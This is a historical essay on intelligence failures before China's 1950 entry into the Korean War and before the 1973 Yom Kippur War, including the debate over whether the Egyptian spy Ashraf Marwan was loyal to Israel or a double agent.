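- On 12 October Stalin, signing himself Fyn Si (1950), sent instructions for Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, on the basis that the Chinese troops were not ready to act. Kim was to evacuate North Korea.
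- On 13 October the Chinese Politburo agreed to go in even without Soviet air cover, as Mao told Zhou in Mao (1950), in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai*. Stalin asked Kim to postpone the evacuation.
- On 14 October Stalin told Kim that "after vacillations" the Chinese had finally decided to help, in Stalin (1950), in *Ciphered Telegram, Feng Xi (Stalin) to Kim Il Sung*.

On 12 October, the day the CIA called intervention improbable, Stalin was corresponding with Mao directly and planning for a war without China. No spy in Beijing could have truthfully reported that day that China would intervene. An accurate warning would have been that China had the troops in place, that Mao wanted to use them, that his colleagues were afraid, and that the decision could go either way within days, depending partly on Soviet air support. Analysts might have added that a continued American advance made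 intervention more likely.

On this evidence, the memorandum's worst fault was that it judged what China would do over the remaining eleven weeks of the year while the decision was still open. It also treated the lack of Soviet air cover as a strong reason for China to stay out. This was a fair reading of Mao's worries on 2 October, but he had overcome them by the 13th.

It is less certain that a better warning would have kept China out. Historians in the 1960s tended to think China would have stayed out if MacArthur's army had stopped at the 38th parallel. *Reconsidering China's Decision to Enter the Korean War* (2023) finds that Mao's fundamental aim was to win Stalin's trust and use the Soviet alliance to protect his regime, which makes the parallel look less important. Stopping there would still have left MacArthur's army less exposed.

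### Prisoners, Unsan and the count

Uncertainty about Beijing's intentions is not much of an excuse after late October, because the Chinese army was by then in Korea. Rose and Cohen both date the first crossings to 13 or 14 October, which is probably a few days early, since the Politburo had only just decided to intervene. On 25 October the Chinese attacked South Korean units, and that evening prisoners told Eighth Army interrogators that there were many more Chinese nearby. The Eighth Army concluded that the Chinese were replacements filling gaps in North Korean units. On 28 October the CIA reported that the presence of independent, organized Chinese units had "not yet been confirmed".

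By October 29, prisoners had convinced the intelligence staff of X Corps, MacArthur's force on the east coast, that China was committing whole units. The next day Major General Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, flew in from Tokyo, interviewed sixteen prisoners and called them "stragglers". Two days later the Chinese attacked an American cavalry regiment at Unsan, in the northwest, and nearly destroyed one of its battalions. Willoughby dismissed the battle as unimportant, according to Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu*.

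MacArthur did start counting Chinese troops, but his estimates stayed too low. The table compares his command's estimates, as Rose and Cohen report them, with Cohen's later figures.

| Date in 1950 | Estimate of Chinese troops in Korea | Number later established |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November | 34,000 | about 180,000 |
| 25 November | 70,000 | about 300,000 |
| 30 November | nearly 210,000 | about 300,000 |

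Willoughby's staff in Tokyo made much better estimates for Manchuria. In early November they reported that China could promptly commit 29 of its 44 divisions along the Yalu. Around the same time, the Americans intercepted a Chinese order for 30,000 maps of Korea, which the Army estimated was enough for 30 divisions, the number China sent. The staff knew roughly how many Chinese soldiers there were but wrongly placed most of them north of the Yalu.

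The Chinese worked hard to hide their troops from American intelligence. They marched with strict camouflage discipline, sheltered in villages and had no radios below regimental level for the Americans to intercept. They also gave their "volunteers" special unit names, which confused American records of which units were where. Hiding was easier because the Americans had few interpreters and MacArthur's bombing campaign against the Yalu bridges took up the reconnaissance planes. When the Chinese broke off and disappeared into the hills around 5 November, American commanders concluded that they had beaten them. The Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, later explained that he had wanted to look weak, make the enemy arrogant and lure them in.

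MacArthur also had a reason to hurry, because his staff expected the Yalu to freeze by mid-December, and the Chinese could then cross it without bridges. Just after Thanksgiving, he launched what he meant to be the last offensive of the war. His staff expected to meet between nine and twelve Chinese divisions. The Chinese counterattacked within days. The U.S. 2nd Infantry Division lost a third of its men, and the Chinese surrounded most of the 1st Marine Division. Over the next two months the UN forces retreated some 200 miles and lost Seoul for the second time.

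### Analysts, the theatre command and civilian leaders

Analysts in Washington made the first mistake. They believed that Moscow made Beijing's decisions and would not let China fight the United States unless Moscow was ready for a world war. They had reasoned the same way about North Korea. Rose notes that a CIA paper of 19 June described North Korea as a satellite with "no independent initiative" that would need Soviet help for a full-scale attack, which Moscow would not give because it did not want general war. Six days later North Korea attacked, and no general war followed. The analysts attributed the invasion to Moscow and kept their theory, although the invasion had just contradicted their assumption that Moscow would not back a local attack unless it was ready for a world war.

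Rose adds that the hunt for communists in American public life had silenced the China scholars who might have objected. Patton (2002), who had worked on the subject in 1952, replied in *A Personal Perspective* that this account was unbalanced and unfair to the analysts of the time. Rose does allow that those analysts understood Stalin, who, according to Rose, asked Mao to avoid a big offensive for fear of war with America. Even this is doubtful, because The Moscow Times quotes Stalin assuring Mao that together they would be "stronger than the U.S.A. and England". Whatever Stalin advised, Mao made the decision to enter the war himself.

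By November the CIA had a new theory that China wanted only to protect its border and the hydroelectric plants on the Yalu. Little evidence supported this theory beyond one or two Chinese broadcasts.

Washington depended on MacArthur's command for basic assessments of the war, and Cunningham (2025) describes the command as an "intelligence fiefdom" that resented the CIA and rejected its estimates. Rose blames an unquestioned belief at MacArthur's Tokyo headquarters that no Asian army could stand up to American power. Cohen warns against blaming MacArthur alone. In early November Tokyo was more pessimistic than the CIA, and MacArthur rejected Marshall's suggestion that China had intervened to protect hydroelectric plants along the Yalu. In Cohen's view, Tokyo's main mistake was to treat the Chinese as a worse-equipped version of the North Koreans. The Chinese had fewer guns and no trucks,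 but they attacked at night and infiltrated on foot, so bombing hurt them less.

Cohen is persuasive about the written estimates but explains less about 30 October, when X Corps had made a correct assessment and Willoughby flew in and replaced it with a wrong one. A later section discusses the psychology, but whatever Willoughby's reasons, nobody outside his chain of command was in a position to check him at the front.

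Truman, Marshall and the Joint Chiefs could have stopped the offensive, and their own orders had anticipated a Chinese entry. But on 31 October, according to the Army history on Korean War Online, Bradley observed that China's actions matched none of the cases they had planned for and were "halfway between" them. MacArthur made the situation harder to judge by advising Washington both that China had not intervened in force and that its troops could force him to retreat. The Chiefs reluctantly let him bomb the Korean ends of the Yalu bridges. General J. Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, proposed that he stop five miles short of the border, but the Chiefs did not order him to.

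One senior official, Edmund Clubb, who ran the State Department's China office, correctly argued for three weeks after Unsan that China had large aims, citing its domestic propaganda. To act on his view, Truman would have had to overrule MacArthur, his most celebrated general, against the advice of his intelligence agencies. On 24 November, as MacArthur's offensive began, those agencies issued a new National Intelligence Estimate that found no definitive sign that China had decided on a large-scale attack.

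## How did Israel's "conception" defeat the warnings of war in 1973?

On the afternoon of 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egypt attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and Syria attacked them on the Golan Heights. Israel had held Sinai and the Golan since the Six-Day War of 1967. Israeli intelligence had watched the two armies assemble and had an agent close to the Egyptian president, and ministers had been arguing about the chance of war since the previous December. But Prime Minister Golda Meir was in much the same position as Truman in November 1950. Until the morning of the attack, the official estimate she received was that war was unlikely.

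### The two propositions

The estimate came from Military Intelligence, a branch of the army, and rested on an assumption that Israelis call the conception. The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the surprise, set it out as two propositions:

1. Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel, and in particular to paralyze the Israeli air force by hitting its main airfields.
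2. Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

The conception held that Egypt would not attack without long-range strike weapons and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Together, these assumptions implied that an analyst could judge the danger on both fronts by watching for those weapons in Egypt, however many tanks Syria massed on the Golan.

The first proposition rested on good evidence. In *Israel's Wars, 1947–1993*, the historian Ahron Bregman traces it to documents from an agent of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, on the Egyptian president's staff. The agent was Ashraf Marwan, son-in-law of the former president Gamal Abdel Nasser, and historians still dispute his loyalties. Egypt was seeking such weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on President Anwar Sadat's talks with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, records an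 agreement to supply a squadron of MiG-23 fighters and ten missile-carrying Tu-16 bombers, which it calls Egypt's deep-strike capability.

The conception's predictions had also held in 1971 and 1972. Egypt had lost most of its air force on the ground in 1967 and had good reason not to risk that again. Sadat talked of war in 1971 but did not start one. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, attributed this to fear of defeat. In July 1972 Sadat expelled his Soviet military advisers, which seemed to leave Egypt weaker.

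Israeli leaders had other reasons for confidence. *The Roots of the "Preconception" before the Yom Kippur War* (Shalom, 2024) examines a speech that Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, gave to senior security officials on 17 July 1973. Dayan argued that the superpowers wanted no war in the region, that the Arab states were divided, and that Sadat was a weak leader of a tired and apathetic public. He did not dwell on the military balance. Egyptian units might open fire on the canal, he said, but a planned war on all fronts was not on the horizon, and if one broke out he would make another speech to explain why. Because this confidence rested on several beliefs, evidence about bombers alone could not have shaken it.

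### Sadat's smaller war

The first proposition rested on the assumption that Egypt would fight only for a victory that required crippling the Israeli air force. Sadat came to want only a foothold across the canal that would break the diplomatic deadlock over Sinai. For this he only had to keep Israeli aircraft away from the crossing, which anti-aircraft missiles could do. Egypt had moved such missiles close to the canal in 1970, in breach of the ceasefire that ended the War of Attrition, a long and costly exchange of fire along the canal. Israel did not respond with force.

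Signs of the change reached Israel in late 1972. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Mossad sources reported in November that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December and then prepare for a bigger operation. He had also replaced his war minister. Meir called a consultation on 1 December, at which Major General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal at "close to zero". Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, had doubts and thought Sadat would avoid a big campaign but start a small war in coordination with Syria. He too, however, expected local incidents rather than a crossing along the whole front.

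When the full cabinet met two days later, several ministers objected that the experts were relying too much on what was logical for Egypt. Meir half agreed, saying of a war that "it isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat then dropped the plan, and the conception survived. Military Intelligence could fairly say that he had backed down again, but he had still been preparing to fight without the weapons he was supposed to be waiting for.

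### Blue-White

In the spring of 1973 Marwan and others reported that an Egyptian attack was imminent. Zeira told the cabinet on 24 April that Egypt was very unlikely to open fire in May, because the Egyptians knew they were inferior and the Soviet Union was telling the Arabs that war would be a disaster. He had probably been more guarded at a General Staff meeting eight days earlier. Shalom quotes a speaker there, most likely Zeira, as saying that if the Egyptians decided to fight, they would do so even if the Russians told them not to.

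This time Israel did not rely on Zeira's estimate. Elazar put the army on an alert known as Blue-White. *We Will be Two Ismails*, a study of Egyptian and Soviet preparations for the war, calls the alert costly. No attack came, so the people who had believed the warnings lost some credibility and Zeira gained authority.

Zeira had been right about May, but perhaps not for the reasons he gave. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, took credit for getting the Soviets to make Sadat wait until after a superpower summit in June. The same study argues that the October timing of a joint attack with Syria had already been determined. On either account Sadat still meant to fight, so the Israelis could infer from the quiet summer only that he had not yet attacked.

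### The warnings of September and October

On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan, whose country was formally at war with Israel, came in secret to warn Meir. By the usual account he told her that Syrian forces had moved into attack positions and that he thought Egypt would cooperate with them. *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), a translation from the Center for Israel Education, records that Dayan accepted Military Intelligence's view. Under the conception's second proposition, Syria would not go to war without Egypt, and Military Intelligence thought it already knew that Egypt would not fight.

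Some junior officers did warn of war. On 1 and 3 October, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, who tracked Egyptian units for Southern Command, gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers that pointed to Egyptian preparations for war, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. Gedalia did not pass them on. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* reports that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack. The commission's final report, as described in JTA's *Segment of Agranat Committee Report Released*, credits Northern Command with warning headquarters and strengthening its own forces, so the Syrian attack was less of a surprise than the Egyptian one.

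Analysts could explain the troops on the canal as part of a large Egyptian exercise, like those Egypt had held there before. But the Mossad had an earlier report that such an exercise might turn into a war, so the exercise could equally have been a reason for alarm.

On the night of 4 October, Israel learned something harder to explain, that the Soviet Union was sending planes to Cairo and Damascus to evacuate its advisers' families. According to minutes published by Israel National News, Zeira told the General Staff that he did not know why eleven Soviet transport planes had come. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes a letter in which Shimon Agranat, the Supreme Court president who chaired the commission, later faulted Zeira for not fully disclosing the intelligence on the evacuation.

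Military Intelligence also had the "special means", secret devices in Egypt that probably intercepted communications. Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that only Zeira could authorize their use, and that from June 1973 his branch ran them for only a few hours every few weeks, as a test. According to commission papers in Israel Hayom's *IDF 'special devices' in Egypt turned off before 1973 war, documents show*, Menachem Digli, who headed collection, repeatedly asked Zeira to activate them before the war, and Zeira refused each time.

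Uri Bar-Joseph, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, argues in *The "Special Means of Collection"* (2013) that Israel's failure to turn on its secret listening devices is the missing explanation for why it mobilized late despite having so much information. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*, he charges that Elazar asked Zeira four or five days before Yom Kippur whether the devices were on, and that Zeira, who feared exposing them too early, let him think they were. Elazar and Dayan could then take the absence of alarming intercepts as good evidence against war, even though the devices were off.

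Adam Raz disputes Bar-Joseph's account of who was responsible, as the title of Raz's *The Voice is Dayan’s Voice* suggests. It is also unclear how much the devices would have picked up. Evidence before the commission, reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*, indicated that at least 93% of officers still did not know on 4 October that they were about to fight. Many of the conversations Israel could have overheard that week would therefore have been between men who thought they were on an exercise. Bar-Joseph, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly (2014), calls Zeira's motive a mystery unlikely to be fully solved, though one psychological study points to a low tolerance for ambiguity.

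### "Lower than low"

At the General Staff meeting on Friday 5 October, generals noted that the Egyptians and Syrians could attack within a very short time. Zeira replied that the odds of a coordinated attack were "lower than low", according to transcripts described in Gross's *‘Odds of war lower than low’*. At Meir's bureau in Tel Aviv the same day, he again said the probability was low, as *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014) recounts from the state archives. Elazar put the regular forces on their highest alert but did not call up the reserves, who made up two-thirds of Israel's battlefield strength. Meir asked Washington to assure Cairo, Damascus and Moscow that Israel did not intend to attack but would hit back hard if attacked.

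Israel collected intelligence well but misinterpreted it. Military Intelligence was the only body that assessed intelligence. The Mossad passed on its reports, but as Meir later told her ministers, assessing them was not its job. Some raw warnings reached Meir, but always with the same reassuring official judgment of what they meant. In Grønning and Stenslie's terms, this is mostly a Type A failure. It fits poorly with Betts's thesis about disbelieving leaders, since Meir and Dayan believed their intelligence service.

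Leaders who thought war unlikely could still have prepared for it, and the Agranat Commission's second reason for the failure helps explain why they did not. Zeira had assured the army that he would always give enough notice of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up of the reserves. The army based its defense plans on this promise and had no properly worked-out plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone. Even someone who doubted the estimate, as Meir sometimes did, had a reason to wait for the promised warning. The commission found no grounds for Zeira's promise. It thought Elazar should have recommended a partial mobilization at the start of the week, in proportion to the forces facing him, and an extensive one by Friday morning even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

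### The morning of 6 October

At 3:50 on Saturday morning Meir's military secretary, Israel Lior, phoned her to say that Zamir had met Marwan in London and that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. She said she had known this would happen and asked what to do now, according to Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*. Zamir's full report, translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, followed within hours. Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99 percent, leaving one percent in case Sadat changed his mind.

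The telegram also contradicted the first proposition. The Egyptians planned to bomb targets in Sinai, bridge the canal under cover of anti-aircraft missiles, take a strip about ten kilometers deep and try to hold it. Their new medium-range missiles were not yet operational. Twelve pilots were in the Soviet Union learning to fly the MiG-23, and Sadat had refused his air commander's request to bring them home. Marwan thought broadcasting the plan might stop the attack by showing the Egyptian command that Israel was ready, and Zamir suggested leaking it to the press. The government did not act on the suggestion.

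At 8:05 Meir met Dayan, Elazar, Zeira and two other ministers. Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War* quotes the minutes. Elazar wanted to mobilize 200,000 men. Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000, with the option of calling up more overnight, because he thought the world would call Israel the aggressor if it mobilized all its reserves before any shots were fired. Elazar replied that 70,000 would look no better abroad than 200,000, and that he would rather Israel win and be accused of starting the war. Zeira still doubted that there would be a war, arguing that Sadat knew he would lose and had not yet given the order. Meir, who had no military experience, sided with Elazar on mobilization, saying that if war came, Israel had to be in the best possible position.

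Elazar also asked to strike first. He said Israel's air force could destroy Syria's by noon but would need another thirty hours to destroy the missiles. Dayan refused to consider it, even five minutes before the Arab attack. Meir was tempted but thought the world would not tolerate a first strike as much of it had in 1967. Tsoref's *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* explains why. Israel's borders were now far from its cities, so it could no longer claim that it had to shoot first. It expected to need American arms and support at the United Nations, and Kissinger had advised its ambassadors never to let Israel appear to have started a war. At 10:15 Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike, and Kissinger passed the promise on to the Soviets and Egyptians.

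Meir had second thoughts about her decision not to strike first. On 7 October, with the Egyptians across the canal and Syrian tanks deep in the Golan, she said that if Israel were ever in this position again it should ignore the world and let the army start. By November she was again defending her decision, telling ministers that Washington might have given Israel nothing if it had struck first. The evidence is mixed. The Americans sent no arms shipments in the first week even though Israel had waited, but Kissinger did help delay a ceasefire that would have left the Arab armies on the ground they had taken. The strike Elazar described would have hit Syria, not the Egyptian crossing.

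The telegram gave the time of the attack only as towards evening, but Zeira told the army 18:00. The attack began at about 14:00. Because of the mistake, the Israelis had four hours less to prepare than they expected, which disrupted the call-up and left the regular tanks on the canal out of position. Meir heard the sirens during a cabinet meeting, just after she had said that the war might start at 16:00. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

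### The Agranat Commission

The government set up the commission in November 1973, after weeks of public pressure. It heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions and published a partial report on 1 April 1974, which blamed Military Intelligence first. Zeira and his head of research, Arye Shalev, had held to the conception after it had "in practice become obsolete", and explained away a deployment of unprecedented size as an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian defensive measure. The commission recommended removing both from their posts. It also recommended dismissing Elazar for misjudging the situation and for the army's lack of preparation.

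The commission treated the politicians differently, considering only the ministers' direct responsibility and leaving their accountability to parliament to others. By that standard Dayan had no duty to order precautions beyond those his generals recommended, and the commission praised Meir for mobilizing on the Saturday morning. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* describes the cabinet meeting that followed. Elazar resigned, protesting that the commission had not judged him and Dayan by the same criteria. Yitzhak Rabin, a former chief of staff, asked whether the cabinet could send the report back, since it had avoided the question of the government's responsibility. The justice minister said it could not. Many Israelis thought Elazar was a scapegoat, and after days of protest Meir announced her own resignation on 10 April.

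The distinction between advisers who err and ministers who reasonably follow them is defensible for the last week before the war but less convincing for the year before that. The cabinet's terms of reference directed the commission to the information received in the days before the war. But in July Dayan had been assuring senior officials that no general war was coming, on grounds that went well beyond Zeira's. He was misled by the conception, but he also held it himself.

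### What the archives have added since 2023

Several of the most revealing documents, including the minutes of the 8:05 meeting and Zamir's telegram, were public before the war's fiftieth anniversary. In 2023 the state archives published a much larger collection, described in Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War, October 1973*. It includes discussions of war warnings from late 1972 onward and a diary kept by Eli Mizrachi, the director of Meir's bureau. The Agranat Commission never saw the diary. Archivists using AI tools then found about 1,000 more pages of his entries, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel uses AI to uncover lost Yom Kippur War pages*.

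The fuller record suggests that the error behind the conception extended beyond one intelligence branch. In December 1972 Elazar accepted Zeira's evaluation, Dayan agreed with its logic, and the objections came mostly from ministers with no military responsibilities, such as those for tourism, religious affairs and health. These ministers had little chance to object again in October. On 5 October Meir consulted only the ministers who happened to be in Tel Aviv, and several of the others did not learn that war was coming until noon the next day, two hours before it began.

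## Was Ashraf Marwan Israel's best source or an Egyptian double agent?

Documents supplied by Ashraf Marwan helped convince Israeli analysts that Egypt would not fight without long-range weapons, but his warning on the night of 5 October 1973 led Israel to call up its reserves. If he was loyal to the Mossad, Israel made poor use of a spy close to Sadat, but if he worked for Egypt, Egyptian deception was partly responsible for what looks like Israeli self-deception.

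Marwan married Nasser's daughter Mona in 1966 and worked in the presidential office. In 1970, according to Mosaic's *Could an Egyptian Spy’s Warning Have Averted the Yom Kippur War?* (2016), he telephoned the Israeli embassy in London and offered classified documents. Uri Bar-Joseph, who later wrote his biography, says in the interview *Uri Bar-Joseph on the Egyptian Spy Who Saved Israel* that Marwan's motives were mostly money and ego. Nasser tolerated no corruption in his family, and Marwan felt that his father-in-law despised him. Nasser died in September 1970, and Sadat, who wanted to show that the family supported him, took Marwan into his inner circle. Marwan, whom the Mossad called the Angel, could now give it minutes of Sadat's talks with Soviet leaders, war plans and information on arms deals.

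### What he reported

The fullest dated list of Marwan's warnings is in an essay for ICGS by a former Military Intelligence analyst, who argues that Marwan was probably a double agent. The table draws mainly on that essay.

| Date | What Marwan reported | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Egypt planned to cross the canal and advance to the Sinai passes, but felt unable to fight without MiG-23s and Scud missiles | No attack |
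| Late 1972 | Sadat was determined to go to war | Sadat dropped his plan for the end of December |
| April 1973 | Egypt was preparing to attack | Israel went on the Blue-White alert; no attack |
| August 1973 | Libya planned to shoot down an El Al airliner | Israel foiled the plot |
| Mid-September 1973 | Egypt and Syria would attack together at the end of the year | They attacked on 6 October |
| 5 October 1973 | Both would attack the next day, towards evening | They attacked at about 14:00 |
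| 19 October 1973 | Egypt had 400 Scuds aimed at Tel Aviv | The claim proved groundless |

The Mossad had other sources for the alarm of late 1972, so it is uncertain which details came from Marwan.

Marwan gave his last warning before the war in two parts. Late on 4 October he phoned the Mossad's people in London and asked for an urgent meeting about "chemicals", which was the code word for an impending war, according to Middle East Eye's *Israel*. Zvi Zamir flew over but did not see Marwan until 23:45 the next night. The warning reached Israel at about three in the morning, eleven hours before the attack.

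### The accusation and the denial

Eli Zeira made the double-agent charge in his 1993 memoirs. The historian Ahron Bregman took it up and publicly named Marwan in 2002. In *The Angel*, a review of Bar-Joseph's biography, Bregman (2016) calls naming him the stupidest thing he ever did. Bregman now holds a milder view. "I don't think he ever became an 'official' double-agent," he says in Aish.com's *The Angel*, but he thinks Marwan chose Egypt at the decisive moment and misled Israel.

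The journalists Ronen Bergman and Yuval Robovitch made the strongest version of the double-agent charge in *Yedioth Ahronoth*, an Israeli newspaper, in September 2025. After four years of work on unpublished intelligence files, they concluded that Marwan had worked for Egypt all along. According to Ynet's *Egypt praises 1973 Yom Kippur war spy after Israeli report*, they found that from late August 1973 he sat in on the meetings where Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez Assad, decided how to fight and chose 6 October for the attack, and that he then gave his Israeli handlers false dates. They also quoted Shlomo Gazit, who rebuilt Israel's Military Intelligence after the war. In remarks released only after his death, Gazit called Marwan "the central cog in Egypt's deception plan".

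Bar-Joseph's *A Question of Loyalty* (2015) examines the main arguments of the double-agent school, calls them groundless and concludes that Marwan was the best source the Mossad had ever had. For the war's fiftieth anniversary in 2023, the Mossad released transcripts of his warnings. Its director, David Barnea, said a joint army and Mossad team had checked Marwan before the war, the services had checked him again afterwards, and both reviews had found him genuine. In 2025 the Mossad declined to answer the journalists' detailed questions and called their findings "baseless and a distortion of historical reality".

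Since then, the argument has produced more commentary than documents. Egyptian newspapers celebrated the investigation as a confession, while *Yom Kippur War*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, still blames Zeira's confidence in his own assessment.

### What the false alarms prove

Marwan's accusers think his false alarms in 1972 and 1973 were deliberate. Each date that passed without an attack made the next warning easier to dismiss, so a double agent had good reason to send them. But an honest source would have sent the same reports if Sadat kept setting dates and moving them.

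Bar-Joseph compared the spring alarm with Israel's other intelligence in *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure* (2023), a study he wrote for Military Intelligence in 1998 and the army later published. In mid-April 1973 two sources reported that Egypt meant to open fire, probably within a month. A third, with good access, soon gave the date as 19 May or 16 June, and another also named 19 May. During May, two well-placed sources reported that Egypt had postponed the war. Bar-Joseph does not name the sources. Marwan was presumably among them, but he did not invent the alarm on his own. If the alarm was a deception, Egypt was running it through several sources at once.

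Nobody has established whether Egypt meant to attack that May. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that the tension was part of his deception, but he told an interviewer in 1974 that he had intended to fight and held back partly because of the coming Soviet-American summit. Assad said that when they met in late April, he persuaded Sadat to wait until the autumn. If Assad was right, Marwan's April warning was accurate when he gave it.

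The false alarms are therefore weak evidence either way. The content of the reports is better evidence, and it suggests that Marwan was a genuine Israeli source. Egypt benefited from Israel's belief that Egypt would wait for better weapons. But in January 1973 Israel learned that Sadat had told his generals in October 1972 to go to war with what they had. Bar-Joseph states that at least some of the high-quality reporting on this change came from the source whose material had formed the basis of the conception. Bregman traces that material to Marwan, so the source was very probably Marwan. It is hard to see why Egyptian intelligence would plant a useful belief and then have the same man report that it was out of date.

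The former analyst points out in reply that Egypt reduced its aim in 1972 from the Sinai passes to a narrow strip along the canal, and he accuses Marwan of withholding this from Israel. Accounts of what Israel knew conflict. But there is an innocent explanation. At the April meeting, the Egyptians showed Assad a plan to take the passes so that he would join the war, although their real objective was smaller. An honest agent who saw that plan would have passed it on to Israel without knowing that it was meant to deceive Syria.

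### The September report

Marwan's report of mid-September is the most damaging part of the record. According to Bar-Joseph, Sadat and Assad chose 6 October for the attack when they met in Damascus on 28 and 29 August. Marwan told the Mossad that they had agreed on the end of the year and, according to Bergman and Robovitch, added that Sadat would probably not attack at all. On 24 September Zamir told the army's General Staff that the Mossad did not expect war soon. Marwan then sent nothing until 4 October. The former analyst finds it suspicious that Marwan, the Mossad's best-placed agent, did not warn in September of an October attack when, by the Mossad's own account, other agents did.

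If Marwan was in the room when Sadat and Assad chose the day of the attack, his September report was a lie. Bergman and Robovitch place him in the planning meetings. Bar-Joseph's study names the Syrian defense minister and Hosni Mubarak, who then commanded Egypt's air force, as present in Damascus. It does not mention Marwan, though it may not list everyone. It also records that on 30 September Sadat told his National Security Council that he was going to war but would not say when. He could have kept the date from Marwan too, or given him a wrong one. The former analyst himself lists, as one possibility, that Egyptian intelligence sometimes used Marwan without his knowledge.

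### What a planted source would have done on 5 October

On 4 October, some forty hours before the attack, Marwan used the code word for war. The next night he gave Zamir the right day, both fronts and a good outline of the Egyptian plan, and suggested that Israel could stop the attack by broadcasting the plan. An agent whose job was to protect the surprise could have stayed silent on 4 October or given a date a week too late.

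Marwan's accusers answer that he warned too late to do harm and so kept his credibility. The British used this method in 1944, when they let "Garbo", a double agent whom the Germans trusted, send word of the Normandy landings too late to matter, so that Germany would believe his next and bigger lie. This explains Marwan's warning only if Egypt needed him for a later lie important enough to justify it. The former analyst suggests the claim of 19 October about 400 Scuds, which he thinks pushed Israel into a ceasefire just as its army was gaining ground in Egypt. Egypt did have some Scuds, and the exaggeration would have suited Sadat. But Kissinger flew to Moscow the next day to negotiate a ceasefire, so Israel was under pressure to stop in any case.

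Marwan's warning also did serious harm to the Arab side. Bar-Joseph thinks the call-up that followed almost certainly saved the Golan, though in Jewish Review of Books' *Our Kind of Traitor* he concedes that no one can know how the war would have gone without Marwan. If Egypt sent the warning, it risked its ally's offensive to protect one agent's reputation.

Egyptian explanations of the warning's purpose are weaker. In Egypt Today's *Israeli media says Ashraf Marwan was ‘spearhead of Egyptian deception’* (2025), Sadat's son Gamal argues that Marwan deceived Israel by giving the wrong time for the attack. Israel lost about four hours to the error, but a deceiver could just as easily have made it lose a day. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ashraf Marwan... The Man of a Single Story*, Nasr Salem, a retired Egyptian general, claims that Marwan helped draw Zamir, the head of the Mossad, away from Tel Aviv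 in the last hours before the war. But Zamir commanded no troops, and the warning he sent from London was worth far more to Israel than his presence at home.

The October evidence counts heavily against the idea that Egyptian intelligence controlled Marwan, but much less against Bregman's version, in which Marwan had divided loyalties and held back his warning until it could do Egypt only limited damage. The September report fits Bregman's version, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Marwan, like most of Sadat's officials, learned the date of the attack only days before it.

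### The arbitration and the balcony

Most of the people who have testified about Marwan had a personal stake in whether he was loyal. Zeira's career ended over the surprise, and he would bear less of the blame if Marwan had been a double agent. Zamir ran Marwan personally and regarded him as a friend. In 2004 Zamir accused Zeira of leaking Marwan's name, and Zeira sued him for defamation. The two went to arbitration under a retired Supreme Court justice, who ruled in June 2007 that Zeira had leaked it. Aish.com reports that the justice also concluded that Marwan had been loyal to Israel, but the dispute he was arbitrating was about the leak.

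Three weeks after the ruling, on 27 June 2007, Marwan fell to his death from the balcony of his London apartment. He had arranged to meet Bregman that day. A British inquest in 2010 could not establish how he came to fall. His widow accused the Mossad, other people suspect Egyptian intelligence, and Bregman has suggested suicide. Egypt gave Marwan a hero's funeral, and President Mubarak said that he had known all the details of what Marwan did for his country. Mubarak may have been telling the truth, but Egypt would have held the same funeral if Marwan had spied for Israel, because it could hardly have announced that Nasser's son-in-law had sold its war plans.

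### What each answer changes about 1973

If Marwan was honest, the failure of 1973 was mainly one of assessment, because Military Intelligence kept its central assumption even though he had reported that it no longer held. If Egypt was running him, the case looks more like Whaley's account of Barbarossa, in which the attacker made the victim sure of the wrong thing. The Mossad would then share the blame. Gazit believed that Israel would have prepared a week earlier without Marwan, and the former analyst also thinks that Military Intelligence would have given adequate warning without him.

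Zeira's conduct makes this hard to accept. He discounted the other signs of war too, and on the morning of 6 October even Marwan's warning did not convince him, as it would have if Marwan had held such influence over him. The former analyst does not excuse Zeira either, because independent reports pointed quite clearly to an attack.

### How to weigh one exceptional source

Accounts differ on how far Israeli officials trusted Marwan. Middle East Eye reports that they ignored his warnings largely because they thought him unreliable. Gazit remembered that they dismissed other alarming news from Egypt by saying "if Marwan didn't tell us about it, it wasn't serious". Both accounts can be true if officials doubted Marwan's warnings but took his silence about a threat as reassurance.

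An agent's silence is evidence that no attack is coming only if he would have known of one and could have reported it. Marwan refused to carry a device that would have let the Mossad contact him, so between mid-September and 4 October his handlers could not easily ask him what the Egyptian build-up meant. His silence therefore deserved little weight, as did the lack of warning from the listening devices Zeira had left switched off.

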